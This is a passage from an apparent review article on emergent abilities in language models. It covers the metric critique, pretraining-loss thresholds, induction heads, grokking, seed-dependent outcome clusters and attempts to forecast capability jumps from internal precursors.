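Later papers have tried to improve on the formula. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats a wrong token as the result of an internal error growing past a threshold, and allows errors within one answer to be correlated. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes most of the risk to a few key tokens, so success on long outputs declines much more slowly than the formula predicts. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, earlier errors increase the rate of decay.

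The steepness comes from the assumption that token errors are independent. If a model gets 80 percent of tokens right (p = 0.8) and answers are five tokens long, independent errors give an exact-match accuracy of 33 percent. If the model instead gets every token right in some answers and every token wrong in the rest, accuracy equals p, so it is 80 percent and exact match adds no steepness. At the other extreme, a model that makes exactly one mistake in every answer also gets 80 percent of tokens right, but its accuracy is zero.

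The last case is plausible. A model might add the digits in each column correctly but always mishandle one carry. If a larger model learns to carry, the number of wrong tokens falls from one to zero, while accuracy rises from zero to 100 percent. If the number of wrong tokens had already been falling by one with each larger model, the last drop looks like another small step. The change in what the model can do is real, but it is visible only in the strict metric, accuracy, and not in the lenient one, the number of wrong tokens.

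The GPT-3 results suggest that treating token errors as independent was a reasonable approximation for those sums, since accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length. But the same number of wrong tokens can produce very different accuracies, so a smooth edit-distance curve doesn't by itself rule out an abrupt change.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

If strict scoring were the whole story, sudden changes would vanish under every suitable continuous metric. Several studies have found that they don't.

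For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam. They plotted accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score against pretraining loss. All three first became better than guessing at about the same loss.

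The Brier score did improve earlier than that, but this doesn't necessarily support the metric explanation, because a Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time, and its Brier score averages 1.5. If it learns to give each option a probability of 0.25 instead, its score drops to 0.75, although any choice it made between the options would still be random. Du and colleagues found that their models scored no better than 0.75 before the turning point. The example also casts some doubt on the LaMDA result, because a smoothly falling Brier score may reflect both less confident predictions and a better ability to identify the right answer.

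Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made a similar check in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, a study of open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with six. On both tests, they saw emergence in both accuracy and a continuous metric based on log-probability.

The word "jump" overstates some of these results. Du and colleagues describe performance as rising gradually once it exceeds chance, and Snell and colleagues model emergence as a flat line that bends into a straight slope. On these exams, the bend remains when the metric changes, but the slope after it need not be steep. Even a bend is enough to make a forecast fail, because a line fitted to the flat part predicts no improvement at any scale.

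Other results show more abrupt changes. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. Sharp transitions occurred as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased, including in the loss on held-out text. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs differing only in their random seed can fall into separate groups of successes and failures, even when scored by a continuous loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

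According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the published scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is evidence against jumps even under ordinary scoring. But the analysis pools models built in many different ways. If each family jumps at its own size, the pooled curve will rise gradually, so the finding is weak evidence about any single family. The curves were also not simple to extrapolate, because some were wavy or U-shaped, and on three of the harder benchmarks scores fell among the largest models.

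The critique by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that a steep exact-match curve for answers of several tokens is poor evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, because steady improvement can produce the same curve. For better evidence of a sharp change, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples, and looking for internal measures that move before the score does. Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues sometimes overlook that they conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly do not rule out real ones.

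### Smooth curves and forecasts

Even when a lenient metric removes a jump, the strict metric may be the one that matters. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but neither is useful to the user, and he sees no natural way to decide how much credit each deserves. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the question is often whether a model can do something at all. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people value, and they advise people who prefer a strict one to use enough test questions to measure low success rates.

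In many long tasks, one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, so the choice of metric is more than a matter of taste. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the logic of p^L to steps instead of tokens. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step thus allows tasks ten times longer, and a user who needs 300 steps would see a useless system become a fairly reliable one. This calculation is simplified, since real models' accuracy per step changes during a task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. But it shows that errors can compound in the task itself, and giving credit for each step doesn't change that.

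*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Barak, 2023) compares emergence to a person learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. A coach who measures height can predict success. This is the most favourable case for the metric critique, because the coach knows both what to measure and the height required.

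Barak argues that many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require a language model to succeed at several things together, and that nobody may know what those things are until some model has solved the task. Addition is unusually easy to break into parts, because the parts are the digits, but it is much less obvious what the parts of finding a software flaw would be. In his view, one could predict a future model's loss exactly and still be unable to list the tasks it will newly solve.

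Prediction is the question the 2023 paper leaves most open. Its tests on language models rescored answers from existing models, including the largest ones. A smooth curve through known results shows that the improvement was gradual by some measure. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a larger model's score from smaller models, and the paper contains no such forecast. Stanford HAI's article about the research nevertheless has the subheading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence.

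A forecast would also have to be accurate. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model's per-token accuracy, p, will be between 0.75 and 0.85. For a five-token answer, that means an accuracy between 24 and 44 percent, which may be good enough. For a 50-token answer, even a narrower prediction of p, between 0.97 and 0.99, gives a wider range of 22 to 61 percent. Both ranges assume independent errors.

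Wei would change his mind if someone could use the accuracy and loss of a group of small models to predict the loss of a large one, and then convert that loss into the large model's exact-match score. He wrote that a lenient metric which made this possible would be "very significant", but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one existed.

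## Do abilities appear at a certain pretraining loss?

Thresholds counted in parameters or FLOP go out of date when somebody trains a smaller model for longer. The Chinchilla formula, with the constants that DeepMind's researchers fitted, gives a loss of about 2.05 for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches the same loss after about 210 billion tokens, using twice the compute. If a model's abilities depend mainly on how well it predicts text, these two should be about equally able despite their different sizes and training compute.

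In the 2024 study discussed in the previous section, Du and colleagues used pretraining loss as the measure of scale and checked whether models of different sizes did equally well at the same loss.

### One curve for every size

Du and colleagues trained their 1.5- and 6-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens and their 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion, saving a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. The models had the same basic architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers then gave each copy 12 tests, one in English and one in Chinese for each of six skills: trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and maths word problems.

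On each test, the scores of all three model sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, but on most tests they fell on separate curves when plotted against compute. On TriviaQA, an English trivia test, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, so a lower loss almost always meant a higher score.

A copy saved halfway through a run is an imperfect stand-in for a finished model. Developers usually shrink the weight updates towards the end of training, which lowers the loss further, and the halfway copy has missed that stage. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and their scores also largely fell on shared curves.

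Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the maths problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them), the three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 11 percent would have a loss of 2.2. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four tests. One of them had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, while a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens got past the threshold.

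The four tests with the same threshold are closer to two independent cases than four, because two contain the same maths problems in different languages and the other two are similar exams. Du and colleagues saw the tests as very different and were surprised that they shared a threshold. They suggest that scores stay flat at first because the tests are difficult. Results on the reading test RACE support this explanation. Like MMLU, it uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it rose from the beginning, so the question format alone can't explain why MMLU scores stayed flat.

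Scores also followed a single curve against loss in two model families from other developers. Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the graphs in Meta's LLaMA paper and found that most points from the four model sizes lay on one trend. The 65-billion-parameter model was an exception early in training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed its curves. Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate copies, also fitted the pattern. However, neither family could be used to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's intermediate scores on either benchmark. The figure of 2.2 therefore comes only from models that one team trained on one body of text.

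A toy experiment gives some independent support for the general idea that abilities appear at a loss threshold. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers of four sizes on sequences of numbers that switched between several labelled series. When a label reappeared, the model had to recall the series and predict its next value. The larger models learned this after fewer examples, but all four began to succeed at a loss of about 0.065 (measured as squared error, so not comparable with 2.2). In another version of the test, the smallest model began to succeed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Continuing a series after seeing one value was a separate ability that appeared at a loss of just over 0.1, so a single task can have more than one threshold.

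### A definition based on loss

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. They rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero, and write performance as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η (eta) is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. This accounts for the older thresholds in parameters. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

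L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that data, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The critical size is the N at which the loss equals η. Setting L(N) = η and subtracting L∞ gives

(N₀/N)^α = η − L∞

Raising both sides to the power 1/α and solving for N gives

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 100 million, α is 0.25 and the threshold η is 2.2. Then η − L∞ is 0.5, and 0.5 to the power −4 is 16, so the critical size is 16N₀, or 1.6 billion parameters. The table shows the results for a four-option test on which accuracy rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 that the loss falls below the threshold.

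| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 2.41 | 25% |
| 0.8 billion | 2.29 | 25% |
| 1.6 billion | 2.20 | 25% |
| 3.2 billion | 2.12 | 33% |
| 6.4 billion | 2.05 | 40% |

The loss falls smoothly, including at 1.6 billion. Someone who had tested only the first three models would have seen no progress.

The critical size also depends on the amount of training text, because L∞ includes the loss added by having too little. If more text lowers L∞ to 1.6, the critical size drops to about 770 million parameters. If there is so little text that L∞ is 2.3, no model is large enough. This may partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored above chance on MMLU while the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, trained on less text, did not.

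Small errors in the threshold change the critical size a lot. If the true threshold in the example were 2.15, the critical size would be 2.4 billion, which is 50% larger. With an α of 0.1, the same error would nearly triple the critical size.

Like Wei and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require an ability to be hard to predict. Once one model has crossed a threshold, its developer can estimate when other models trained on the same data will cross it. But developers can't locate a threshold this way until some model has crossed it, so they can't use the method to predict an ability's first appearance. Du and colleagues say that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

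### How far the result answers the metric critique

The threshold on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with either the Brier score or the probability given to the correct option. The Brier score is weaker evidence, because a model can score worse than the guessing level of 0.75 and still know something. For example, a model that always puts full confidence in one of four options and is right 40 percent of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, although guessing would be right only 25 percent of the time.

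The probability of the correct option is better evidence. If a model's choices are unrelated to the question, this probability averages 25 percent however confident the model is, because the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options. It would also show a gradual gain in knowledge that accuracy missed. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so even a two-point rise in accuracy would have been distinguishable from chance. The case against the metric explanation is therefore strong for these exams.

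The evidence is much weaker for the maths problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. The model has to write out several steps and reach exactly the right number, so small gains at each step could produce a late, steep rise in the score. GSM8K also has only 1,319 test questions, so a model that solved one problem in 2,000 would score zero about half the time. The maths results may therefore have the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

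Du and colleagues also challenge the finding that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 on a two-option task, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If they are right, this shows that a curve can be smooth even when most of the models on it do worse than chance.

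### When equal loss doesn't mean equal ability

The figure of 2.2 is hard to apply to other models because loss per token depends on the tokenizer and the text. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. A model with a loss of 2.2 per token under the first has a total loss of 550 on the passage. A model that predicts the passage equally well with the second tokenizer has the same total loss, but 2.75 per token. Researchers can correct for the tokenizer by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, but they still have to choose which text to measure.

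A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions, either, because loss also falls when a model becomes more confident in predictions that are already correct. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.6 every time always ranks it first and has a loss of 0.51. A second model gives the right token 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.3 in the tenth, where it prefers a wrong token. It makes more mistakes, but its loss is only 0.13. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They show that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate.

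Controlled experiments have produced models with nearly equal loss but different abilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in blanks in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations and tested it on related tasks. Larger models did 2.0 to 6.9 percent better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. They also trained one model normally and interfered with the training of another. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but accuracy on one task was 89.9 percent and 83.1 percent, respectively.

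Du and colleagues answer that the theory behind these results applies only near the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. Liu and colleagues agree that reaching that loss on real text is not currently practical. The two teams also tested different things. Two models that give identical probabilities to every possible continuation will answer any prompt alike, even if their internal representations differ. Training a classifier on those representations, or fine-tuning the models (training them further on a narrower task), can still reveal a difference.

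These differences matter in practice because developers train their models further before release. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during pretraining. Some had similar losses but performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and in some comparisons the model with the lower loss did worse.

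Architecture can also affect how well a model performs at a given loss. A mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large models, uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that loss closely tracked the performance of such models on most kinds of task, but that models using a smaller share of their parameters did worse on some tasks at a similar loss. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), adding parameters kept lowering the pretraining loss and improving trivia results, but mathematical reasoning got worse beyond a certain size. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) notes that models designed to reason internally, without writing out their steps, often perform well on tasks despite a higher loss.

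Even models with the same design and data can differ by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each size. It found that some abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, although training as a whole was smooth.

The training data has a larger and more consistent effect. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured loss on ordinary text and loss on the correct answers to test questions for more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relation between the two losses, while changing the model's size, tokenizer or architecture usually made little difference. Even switching from a transformer to Mamba, a quite different architecture, had little effect.

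The effect can be large, as two of their models show. Both were Llama-style transformers with 417 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, and the other on C4, a more general collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 over five bodies of text, but on the correct answers to MMLU questions, the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense, so neither model was better at everything. Architecture made a smaller difference. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a slightly higher loss on text (3.63) than its Llama counterpart, but a lower average loss on the test answers (3.88 against 4.04).

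Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about data in *Small-Scale Experiments*. When they trained models with randomly varied architectures on the same text, models with equal loss had similar abilities. The relation between loss and score differed from task to task, and lower loss did not always mean a higher score. The models had only 4 to 268 million parameters, and models that small are likely to score near chance on a hard exam whatever their design, so their similarity is weak evidence about difficult abilities.

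The condition about data seriously limits forecasters, because developers often change the training text from one generation of models to the next, and a loss threshold measured on the old mixture may be wrong for the new one. Lourie and colleagues accept that small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data changes, and they recommend using loss only to compare models trained on the same data.

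## What could cause a real jump during training?

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed, which suggests that something inside the model changes much faster than its average loss. To identify it, researchers save copies of a model at intervals during training and examine its internal workings. They follow one model over time, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. If an ability forms quickly during training but small models never develop it, a developer comparing finished models will see it appear between one size and the next.

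### A circuit that forms quickly

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how these heads let a model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just processed "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has tagged each token with the one before it, so "Dursley" carries the tag "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that tag to find "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The procedure also works on random tokens, so the model can't simply have memorised the phrase.

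"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This gap shows how much a model gains from earlier text. In models with at least two layers, it grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. The overall loss curve had a small bump in the same period, and the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. An induction head relies on the output of a head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models can't form one, and their gap never jumped.

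To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads, which normally need two layers, could form in one. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small trained models also took away much of the benefit of earlier text. The team did not run removal tests on its largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

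This is a real jump on a continuous metric, but it can't explain why one size of model can add and a smaller one can't. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing did not depend on size in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. It depended on the training settings:

tokens before induction heads form ≈ T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

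Here B is the batch size (the number of passages processed per weight update), C is the length of each passage in tokens, and T is a fitted constant. Doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed to form induction heads by about 55 percent. The predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986. Every version of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so presumably even the versions that failed at addition had formed induction heads long before training ended.

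A model's behaviour can change quickly even if no single component does. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of small transformers learning a labelling task dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of the heads involved had developed gradually, and their combined effect caused the sharp drop.

### Delayed generalization

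In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network saw half of the entries and had to work out the rest. Within 1,000 training steps, it gave the right answer for nearly all the entries it had seen. It improved little on the others until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy on them. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

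In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a similar network was doing during the wait. The network eventually learned to do modular addition by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, turning by 9 hours and then by 5 more lands on 2. The network first memorised the training examples, then gradually built up the rotation method while still using the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped late in training, long after the rotation method had begun to form.

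Grokking experiments usually repeat a small dataset thousands of times, whereas pretraining uses an enormous dataset and repeats much less of it. The delay also depends on the setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking hold in large-scale pretraining.

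Two later studies come closer to pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters generalised long after it had memorised the relevant data. As it generalised, its routes through the experts (the parts of the network it switches on for each token) became more similar and consistent. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models saw the data only once and at first did badly on both training and test examples. They built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered the task, so features can build up unseen without a memorisation stage.

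### Many small jumps with a smooth total

Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a given quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose one token in a million depends on a certain skill, and learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005, too little to see on a graph.

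The theory also explains why the total loss follows a power law. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after a model has learned the first n skills, the total frequency of the remaining skills is roughly proportional to n^−α. The avoidable part of the loss shrinks at the same rate. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives a scaling law like the one Kaplan and colleagues measured.

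Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on 500 artificial puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. For each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly.

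The results were less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually predicts a slower fall in loss during training than actually occurs.

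Competition for a model's limited capacity could produce jumps between model sizes. Gu and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text, explain their sharp transitions this way. As Berti and colleagues describe it, a model uses its capacity on whatever lowers the loss most, so it doesn't store rare facts until it is large enough or the facts become common enough. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, when biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times.

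### Tasks that need several skills

A task may also require several abilities at once. For example, a model may have to understand a question's wording, recall a fact and do a calculation. If success at each part is independent of the others, the model's chance of answering correctly is the product of its chances of success at the three parts.

| Model | Understands | Recalls | Calculates | All three |
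|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 30% | 6% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| D | 80% | 65% | 70% | 36% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

Each skill improves in equal steps, but the combined score gains 5 points, then 11, 19 and 28. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match on a long answer, except that here the parts are different abilities.

One missing skill can also keep a model's other skills from raising its score. If model E couldn't calculate at all, it would score zero despite its strong reading and recall. If it then learned to calculate in one step, its score would jump to 65 percent.

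*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found this effect in image-generating diffusion models. The models learned concepts at different times, and their ability to combine them in new images appeared suddenly because it depended on the product of their progress on each concept. The experimenters used synthetic images and chose the concepts themselves, so they knew which ones to measure.

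Information about simpler tasks is sometimes enough to predict performance on a task that combines them. In a 2026 study of the order in which skills appear, Liu and colleagues predicted the whole learning curve of combined tasks without testing the models on them during training. They based the predictions on how closely the tasks resembled each other inside the model. The predictions explained on average 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. But these were simple text tasks, and the method used results on related tasks from the whole training run, which is easier than predicting later performance from earlier results.

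### Two clusters of outcomes

In all these accounts, the model's size and data determine the result of training. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that chance also affects it. Besides the counting runs mentioned earlier, they trained small transformers on addition, with 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For counting, they trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

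At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters. Some runs learned a method that worked on longer problems, while others, trained the same way, mostly failed. As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped, but the average score and the share of successful runs (those above 20 percent accuracy) rose much more gradually.

For example, suppose successful runs score 80 percent and failed ones score zero, and the chance of success at five model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score over many seeds then rises in a straight line, from 8 to 24, 40, 56 and 72 percent. But a developer who trains one model per size might see a jump, with scores of 0, 0, 0, 80 and 80 percent. The chance of seeing a single jump and no drop is 57 percent, though the jump could come at a different size. About 41 percent of series would include a drop from one size to the next.

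Drops like these can happen because fewer training runs succeed, even if the successful ones keep improving. In a certain range of widths, wider networks did worse at counting on average for this reason.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they started with two finished models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives the number as 20 for the larger model.

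When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 percent, some still scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 were around or above the guessing level. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10 percent, so a bigger model and more relevant data had similar effects.

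A third experiment trained small transformers on a grammar task, turning sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. Most six-layer models learned to move the correct verb every time, but some consistently moved the first verb in the sentence. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent and seldom followed either rule consistently.

The clusters remained when the researchers used continuous metrics. For addition, they used the highest token loss in each answer, since an average would hide a rare mistake. For MMLU and grammar, they used the loss on the correct answer. On MMLU, this revealed extra clusters among weak models that accuracy had grouped together. The models' general training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster.

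These results don't fit either side of the dispute well. The clusters stayed separate under a continuous metric, which should have merged them if strict scoring caused the jumps. But some models smaller than the size at which one series jumped also succeeded, so the ability didn't first become learnable at that size. There was still a minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. One-layer counting models never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were, and highly successful addition models appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer.

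A forecaster would therefore need to predict both the chance of success and the score of a successful run, and can't separate the two with only one model per size. The Qwen experiment doesn't show how large this problem is in ordinary pretraining, because its models had already been pretrained and had to relearn how to use what was left. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that most abilities appeared at similar stages across pretraining runs, though a few runs differed substantially.

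### Learning the multiple-choice format

The near-zero MMLU scores are far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. According to Zhao and colleagues, these models had not learned to answer with one of the listed options. A model can therefore rise from near zero to 25 percent by learning this format, without knowing any more about history or medicine. To score higher, it also has to use what it knows about the subject.

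The scoring method can hide this problem. If a tester checks only which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, a model that doesn't understand the format will score around 25 percent, the same as a model that understands it but knows nothing. Some small models may therefore know more than their MMLU scores suggest. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format drives the jumps on this test, but Du and colleagues' results on RACE suggest that it isn't the whole explanation.

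### Forecasting a jump from inside the model

If an internal mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, a developer could watch for it and get a warning. Researchers have found examples in language models as well as in grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study in which attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test rose. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found sudden changes beneath smooth loss curves by breaking the loss into components and grouping examples that changed together. But nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because the researchers knew what the finished mechanism looked like before they searched for it in copies of the model saved earlier in training.

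In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when transformers would gain the copying ability that induction heads provide, and fixed the forecasting rules before seeing the results. The warning sign was the earlier head that tags each token with the one before it. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Copying appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning sign appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of the training time, and its timing ranked the runs almost perfectly by when copying would appear (rank correlation 0.977). The best rule based on training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

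To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None triggered the warning. Howe then applied the unchanged rule to new models in two blind tests. It predicted the right 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

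Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails. In a language where tagging the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not learn to copy. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour as well removed these false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. Halving the learning rate (the size of each weight update) more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability's appearance, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84 percent of the way to the ability's appearance. A forecast based on this proportion was right in all 5 further runs.

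*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that every ability will have such a warning sign. In its mathematical model of softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers, copying appears discontinuously and without a precursor. This may be compatible with Howe's results, because the warning there came from a separate head that forms earlier. But a developer who wants more notice would also need a warning sign for that head.

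The order of events seems to carry over to somewhat larger models. Howe found that the tagging head appeared before the copying ability in public models from three families, Pythia and two generations of OLMo, with up to about a billion parameters. The saved copies were too far apart for precise timing, and each model was trained only once. The lead times come only from the two-layer networks. If the 84 percent figure held for an ability that formed 60 days into a large training run, the alarm would come about nine days before it, but nobody has tested this.

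The greater obstacle is that most abilities that worry developers, such as finding software flaws, have no known precursor to watch for. Researchers had studied induction heads for years before Howe built an alarm for them. Howe also calibrated the alarm on dozens of training runs, including some in which the model could never learn the ability, but a developer of a frontier model usually has only one run.

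## Are emergent abilities only in-context learning?

The copying ability in Howe's experiments is a simple kind of in-context learning, or picking up a task from the prompt. In their 2024 ACL conference paper, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that nearly all the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent also result from in-context learning. If they are right, larger models got better at one general skill rather than gaining dozens of separate abilities, and a developer who could forecast that skill might be able to forecast the abilities that depend on it.

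### The argument

Most of the catalogue's tasks came with few-shot prompts. Lu and colleagues object that the solved examples in such a prompt teach the model the task. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) illustrates this with Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, which answers 12 when given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", because each answer in the prompt is one more than the true sum. On this view, a good few-shot score shows that a model can learn from examples but is weak evidence of what it could do before it saw them.

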